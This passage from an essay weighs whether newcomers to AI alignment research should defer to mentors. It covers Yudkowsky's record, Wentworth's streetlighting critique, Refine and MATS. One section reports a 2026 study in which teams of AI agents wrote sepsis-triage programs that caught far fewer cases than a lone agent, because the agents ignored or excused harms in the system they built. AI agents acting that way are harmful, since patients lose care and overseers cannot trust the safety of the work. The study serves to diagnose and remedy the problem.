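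In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement using some deep insights and little computing power to write an AI that could improve its own code. Progress since then has relied on enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel concluded that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk any more than to other smart people who have thought about it at length.

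Garfinkel said that he had picked the examples to show a particular bias and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He later conceded that he hadn't weighed them enough against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights, which left his main conclusion poorly supported. So the examples are good evidence of overconfidence, but they don't show how Yudkowsky compares with anyone else.

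Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that a mixed record comes with being early. He said most people with cleaner records had never made any big claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and he would trust Yudkowsky's general direction on that over almost anyone's. Garfinkel replied that a person can be an unusually original thinker without giving unusually reliable probabilities.

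Shah defended using probabilities, at least for people who have to make decisions now. If AI is 99.99 per cent likely to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would otherwise cause extinction matters in only one future out of 10,000. If the figure is below 50 per cent, that work keeps more than half its value. Ngo answered that a funder should give each worldview a share of the money and spend that share on whatever the worldview most recommends. Shah pointed out that the size of the shares still matters, because cutting one from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the budget.

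A newcomer can't divide herself among projects the way one can divide a budget. Garfinkel's evidence also doesn't show whether someone would make a good mentor, since a researcher can be badly wrong about dates and still be excellent at spotting a flawed experiment. Nanda recommends deferring subject by subject. He would trust a Cambridge mathematics professor about mathematics but not about the best way to teach it, because the professor probably hasn't tried enough alternatives. He also warns that many mentors are not great researchers and may have bad taste, which a beginner would struggle to detect.

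### Mentors and first projects

In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Ngo says that a shortage of mentors is holding alignment back, and that people with little research experience should above all look for the best mentor they can find. He adds that this mentor may not work on alignment, since most of the best researchers don't yet. A newcomer who takes this advice goes to the mentor for research skills, and may have to look elsewhere for a view of which alignment problems matter. But Ngo says anyone starting a doctorate should check that the supervisor would be excited to oversee alignment-relevant work, because doctorates are long and there may not be much time.

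He says bluntly that beginners who want to do purely conceptual work should assume it is useless until it leads to code or theorems, and should expect to produce those themselves. His list of research that newcomers overrate includes Wentworth's work on natural abstractions (the idea that very different minds would arrive at many of the same concepts), which suggests that some newcomers defer to Wentworth too.

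For a first project, Ngo suggests reproducing a published machine learning paper, starting with something simple such as image classification rather than a paper on alignment. Once the results roughly match, the newcomer can try the method on new data or make a small improvement. For interpretability, Nanda similarly recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then a few weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. Coming up with good ideas is the slowest skill to learn, so he tells beginners to get their early ideas from a mentor or by extending a paper. Ngo thinks people can occasionally do great work without a mentor, but that they should choose research in which they can quickly discover their mistakes.

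Shah tells junior researchers to generally defer to their adviser when selecting projects. He thinks their own ideas are often bad because they don't know the existing work, have misunderstood what the field is trying to do, or lack hands-on experience. He also thinks clever reasoning rarely makes up for these gaps. As they gain experience, he wants them to rely more on their own convictions and eventually to have strong beliefs, including ones that go against the experts.

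*How to succeed as an early stage researcher*, by a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, goes further and tells newcomers to "fit into an established paradigm". Looking for an idea that everyone has missed might be good in theory, but a beginner probably knows too little to find one. The obvious reply is that alignment has no established paradigm to fit into. Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody is close to knowing how to look for a solution. If that's true, a mentor can't teach a newcomer how to find one. The advice makes more sense if "paradigm" refers to a single school, in Kuhn's later sense of the word.

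The gap in experience between newcomer and mentor may also be small, and a few extra years give a mentor little advantage on questions that take years to test. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that people who join a small, fast-growing field at the right time can very quickly become some of its most experienced members. He had been doing full-time safety research for little more than a year when he wrote his 2022 account.

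Employers often want something other than original views. Shah's *FAQ* (2021) distinguishes research leads, who set agendas, from research helpers, who need less research experience and carry out projects that leads propose. Nanda says weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down otherwise promising researchers. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Shah said his own team's main difficulty had shifted from working out the ideal approach to getting obviously useful measures adopted inside a complicated organisation. A newcomer could help with that while deferring on almost every large question about alignment. But these are the needs of teams that have already decided what to build.

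## Where the two sides disagree, and the evidence

A newcomer who joins such a team relies on its judgement about what is worth building as well as its skill in building it. Nanda and Shah think this is usually worthwhile for a beginner. Wentworth thinks most of the field has poor judgement about what to work on, and by the end of 2024 he no longer expected this to change.

### Is the field's taste worth borrowing?

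Wentworth had hoped for years that alignment would acquire a paradigm and then progress much faster. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he writes that this hope is "basically dead". He says something like a paradigm has begun to form, but around problems that are easy to make progress on. He calls this "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

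His main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, also called Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. He makes small but tangible progress, which is much easier to see than whether he has made humanity safer, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

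This selection effect could be strong. Suppose 50 newcomers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one, and each year 20 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second stay. After two years, two people remain on the hard problem and 32 on the easy one. A newcomer looking for a mentor would find 94 per cent of those who stayed working on the easy problem, whether or not it mattered. Wentworth accepts that easy problems could be the right ones under his model. But if he is right about selection, a topic's popularity among senior researchers is poor evidence of its importance.

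He also thinks that individual researchers notice the central difficulty, see no way to begin, turn to something easier, and justify the choice afterwards. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. But he takes it as given that most of the field is streetlighting and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, so the postmortem explains this pattern without showing that it exists.

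The researcher Leo Gao replied by comparing alignment with work on making AI more capable. Specialists in language and computer vision used to insist that neural networks learned only surface patterns, so bigger networks brought nobody closer to real intelligence. Many of the weaknesses they identified were real, but they were wrong that bigger networks brought no progress. Gao reckons that at least 90 per cent of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, are useless for building general AI, yet the field has advanced alarmingly fast. Wentworth agreed that most work in any field is bad, but said that in alignment the bad work also attracts the most followers. Gao answered that capabilities research had long had the same problem. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early large language model, and hardly anyone noticed an important paper on how performance improves with scale.

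The two men did agree about interpretability. Wentworth said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times as long as it seems to have, although he thinks most of the work in it is bad too. So even in his view, a newcomer who adopts an interpretability researcher's taste isn't simply choosing easy problems over the core ones. Gao named four other lines of work he considered promising, including the study of deliberately misaligned models and methods for supervising very capable ones. Wentworth called all four basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people, though he later made an exception for one group of theorists.

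LessWrong users reviewed the postmortem about a year later as part of the site's annual review, to which 94 people contributed reviews, according to *Voting results for the 2024 review*. One reviewer gave it −4 points, arguing that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability", meaning that researchers rightly choose problems they can make progress on. This reviewer also said that Wentworth got checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of MATS participants, and that most of the post amounted to a complaint that other people's taste differed from his. Another reviewer gave it +4 and found the account of flinching insightful, but thought that people with good enough taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the whole problem.

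Shah's reasoning about the other Alice and Bob implies that a much better chance of progress can justify working on a less important problem. But if debate contributes nothing to the safety of superintelligent AI, no amount of progress on it will help. Wentworth and his critics mostly disagree about how important such problems are, and neither the postmortem nor the reviews offer a way to measure this. Wentworth's allies are split too. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, the theory conference that Wentworth holds up as a model, called blanket dismissals of mainstream work silly. He endorsed a colleague's advice that people who disagree with the mainstream should show that it is wrong or do the job better.

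### Whether alignment still lacks a paradigm

Some alignment research in 2026 looks much like Kuhn's normal science. Shen and colleagues found that teams of AI agents can behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model. Later that year, in *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) reused two programming tasks from that study, confirmed the gap, and tried to explain and close it.

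In one task, agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program has to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis, the program must treat at least 27 people to reach 95 per cent, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents can't meet both goals, so their program shows which one they favoured. When a manager and eight coders all ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases their programs caught was about 59 percentage points lower than for programs written by an agent working alone.

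Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, an idea from studies of human bystanders. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system for harm and more likely to ignore or excuse any they found. Asking agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety. The team also released its software for these experiments. A newcomer to this work would find a shared problem, shared data and a fairly clear idea of what would count as an improvement.

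Researchers disagree about which work bears directly on aligning superintelligent AI. *PSA* claims that almost nobody does such work, and its list of those who do includes the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind and scattered individuals. It classes capability tests, policy and most work on detecting misalignment as indirect. Its two authors later called their original title "unnecessarily provocative" and said they weren't confident about where to draw the line. One researcher replied that a few hundred people were probably doing direct alignment work, if one counts gradual improvements to current methods. Another couldn't see why a speculative form of interpretability should count when making deployed models more honest did not.

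Another commenter asked what "alignment" meant here. It could mean methods that work for AI of any ability, or only methods for the first superintelligent systems, which might then help to align their successors. The second task could be much easier. Researchers who give such different counts of the people working on their main problem have not agreed on what the problem is, as Kuhn would expect in a field without a paradigm. The field as a whole still seems to lack one, though the researchers studying current models have something close to their own. They can teach a newcomer to run a good experiment on a team of agents, but they can't yet show researchers in other schools that the experiment was worth running.

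### Do newcomers who think for themselves have new ideas?

The case for independence assumes that people who work things out alone will reach different ideas. Wentworth's own observations count against this. In 2022 he estimated that about 75 per cent of newcomers from machine learning start with some version of the same idea, training an AI to help align AI. More theoretical newcomers tend to reinvent methods by which an AI infers what people want from their behaviour, and Wentworth started with one of these himself. He thought most newcomers took about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful. He described all these impressions as highly subjective and tentative, and said he based the five-year figure on very limited data.

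He was explaining why funders shouldn't back everyone who wants to try. That strategy works if the attempts fail for different reasons, but these mostly fail for the same ones. So newcomers can make the same mistakes even without copying anyone.

The estimate also depends on Wentworth's opinion of the idea. A commenter thought that "train an AI to help with aligning AI" was a whole area of research rather than a bad proposal. *PSA* notes that by 2026 many researchers were trying to align current and next-generation models so that these could help align later ones. A newcomer who arrives at this plan alone has either made a typical beginner's mistake or rediscovered one of the field's main strategies, depending on who is judging. The five-year figure has the same weakness, because Wentworth decides when a person's work has become plausibly useful.

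In 2022, Adam Shimi ran an incubator called Refine at the alignment company Conjecture. He looked for resourceful people with unusual ways of thinking, and aimed to help them develop radically different research agendas. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that none of the five participants met that goal. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing ones. One was still developing an idea, another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the last wanted more training before working on alignment.

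Results from five people are weak evidence. Even if each had a one-in-five chance of producing a radically new agenda, which would be remarkably high, a group of five would produce none about a third of the time. Shimi also counted only a few weeks after the programme ended, while Wentworth estimated that most newcomers would need years. Another researcher thought the standard was too harsh, because even when a programme does everything right, its most common successes are variations on existing approaches.

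Refine wasn't a clean test of outsiders either. Shimi had advertised mainly where effective altruists and LessWrong readers gather, so the group was fairly uniform, with no chance of a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have started with a tour of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in theories of alignment. Still, the participants published about 25 posts on a forum for alignment research, and several established researchers told Shimi that the participants had come to understand the problem deeply, though some had worked on alignment before. All five participants said that Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. When a reader asked whether MATS or similar programmes had comparable figures, Shimi knew of none, so nobody could say whether apprentices did better.

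Shimi came to doubt the goal itself of training people to find new directions. He wrote that it leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation, and he preferred to work on that question directly. Conjecture planned no second cohort. Others tried something similar in 2026 with the first AFFINE seminar, an intensive retreat where participants taught one another and looked for new ways to frame alignment's deepest difficulties. Its organisers wrote *AFFINE a retrospective* a month later, too soon to know whether any new frame was good.

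Commenting on Wentworth's estimates, a senior researcher from another discipline gave a reason to follow the advice to bring in knowledge that the field lacks. The commenter argued that insiders share tools, analogies and tastes as well as theories, so they explore only a small part of what is possible. Outsiders avoid this but lack much of what insiders correctly know. The commenter therefore recommended pairing accomplished outsiders with alignment experts, and admitted to being interested in such an invitation. By the end of 2024, Wentworth had tried training people to make progress on the hardest problems and concluded that "there just isn't a substitute for years of technical study".

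### Learning from a mentor without deferring

Wentworth had been more hopeful in the summer of 2022, when he trained about a dozen people through MATS. They practised finding holes in plans for aligning AI, argued in teams, and dropped their projects for new ones, most of them several times. They spent two days learning to predict Wentworth's objections and a third learning to predict Yudkowsky's. Wentworth calls an imagined version of someone who comments on one's ideas a "shoulder advisor". Otherwise he gave little direct feedback, because he didn't want the participants to get used to deferring to his judgement.

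Wentworth's impression was that the programme saved the median participant about three years. Participants' project ideas seemed to him about as good as those of people three years further along. He had no comparison group, and he judged the results himself. A participant who had only absorbed his opinions would also have proposed projects he liked, so his impression doesn't show whether participants were learning or deferring. Judges from a rival school could have tested this better by rating the participants' proposals alongside those of similar people who hadn't attended, without knowing which were which.

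Radford Neal, a statistician, worried that this kind of training would teach people to accept the field's reasons for rejecting ideas. A newcomer suggests one plan after another, and a more experienced person explains why each will fail, until the newcomer thinks of something nobody has tried. But the second plan may have been good and the standard objection to it mistaken. Neal thought a newcomer would find it easier to question an objection in a paper than one a mentor raised in conversation. Wentworth replied that he wanted people to look for the holes in their own plans, preferably among peers they would readily contradict, with only occasional help from more experienced researchers.

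Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, suspected that imaginary Yudkowskys had on average harmed the field by pushing people to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's concepts. Wentworth said he had chosen the exercise to keep his views separate from the participants' own. Several times, when he disagreed with a participant's claim, the participant replied that their model of him had predicted his disagreement. Wentworth conceded that this was only indirect evidence, but it does suggest that those participants could understand his view and still reject it. It doesn't address Kulveit's concern, because people can dispute a mentor's conclusions while still framing every question as the mentor does.

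Most apprenticeships put more pressure on newcomers to agree. The researcher who spoke with 75 fellows, most of them in AI governance, also noted that fellowships usually last eight to twelve weeks and often come with an unspoken deal that the fellow will work on the mentor's agenda. Spending three weeks questioning that agenda would take up at least a quarter of the fellowship and produce no paper to show a future employer. Some mentors let fellows work on roughly whatever they like. Wentworth guessed that people mature more slowly at organisations with one agenda, such as OpenAI, than at places where colleagues hold many different views, such as DeepMind. If he is right, a newcomer choosing a mentor should also consider how widely the mentor's colleagues differ in their views.

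MATS has had to decide how much independence to ask of its participants. In a 2023 open letter to the programme, one writer argued against maximising originality because the field had limited resources and little time. The writer thought the field could support perhaps five to seven basic approaches to alignment, or fewer, and that combining existing approaches would cover nearly everything that mattered. MATS replied that it didn't aim to maximise originality. It wanted participants to combine broad knowledge, technical depth and original thinking, so it supplemented mentoring with seminars and regular one-to-one meetings with its staff about research strategy, and was planning workshops on originality. The person replying for MATS thought, however, that alignment might still need a radically new paradigm.

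Benson-Tilsen has tried to make newcomers more independent at several programmes, including MATS. At workshops he watched them ask established people, himself among them, what was important and what they should work on. He never found a way to show them that they were absorbing a consensus, or why that mattered. This is one mentor's recollection, but it suggests that a mentor who dislikes deference can't prevent it just by saying so.

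In *Tools for deferring gracefully* he therefore concentrates on making deference visible. He advises people to admit when they are deferring and to name the person they got an idea from, so listeners don't count one source twice. Someone who believes alignment is hard might say that every expert whose writing makes sense to them thinks so, but that they haven't tried it themselves. They then contribute only their judgement of whose writing makes sense. If a critic challenges the belief, they can suggest arguing with one of those experts instead of improvising a defence or changing their mind on the spot.

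Benson-Tilsen also suggests that newcomers decide in advance what would make them stop trusting an adviser, such as visible errors in the adviser's main argument. This suits beginners who can't yet judge a research agenda but can notice when its author keeps getting simpler things wrong. He thinks of the adviser as a steward of the newcomer's judgement, which the newcomer can take back. Nanda's habit of paraphrasing his mentors would help the newcomer decide when to do that. Benson-Tilsen offers no evidence that any of these tools improves anyone's research, and he says he uses them only a bit.
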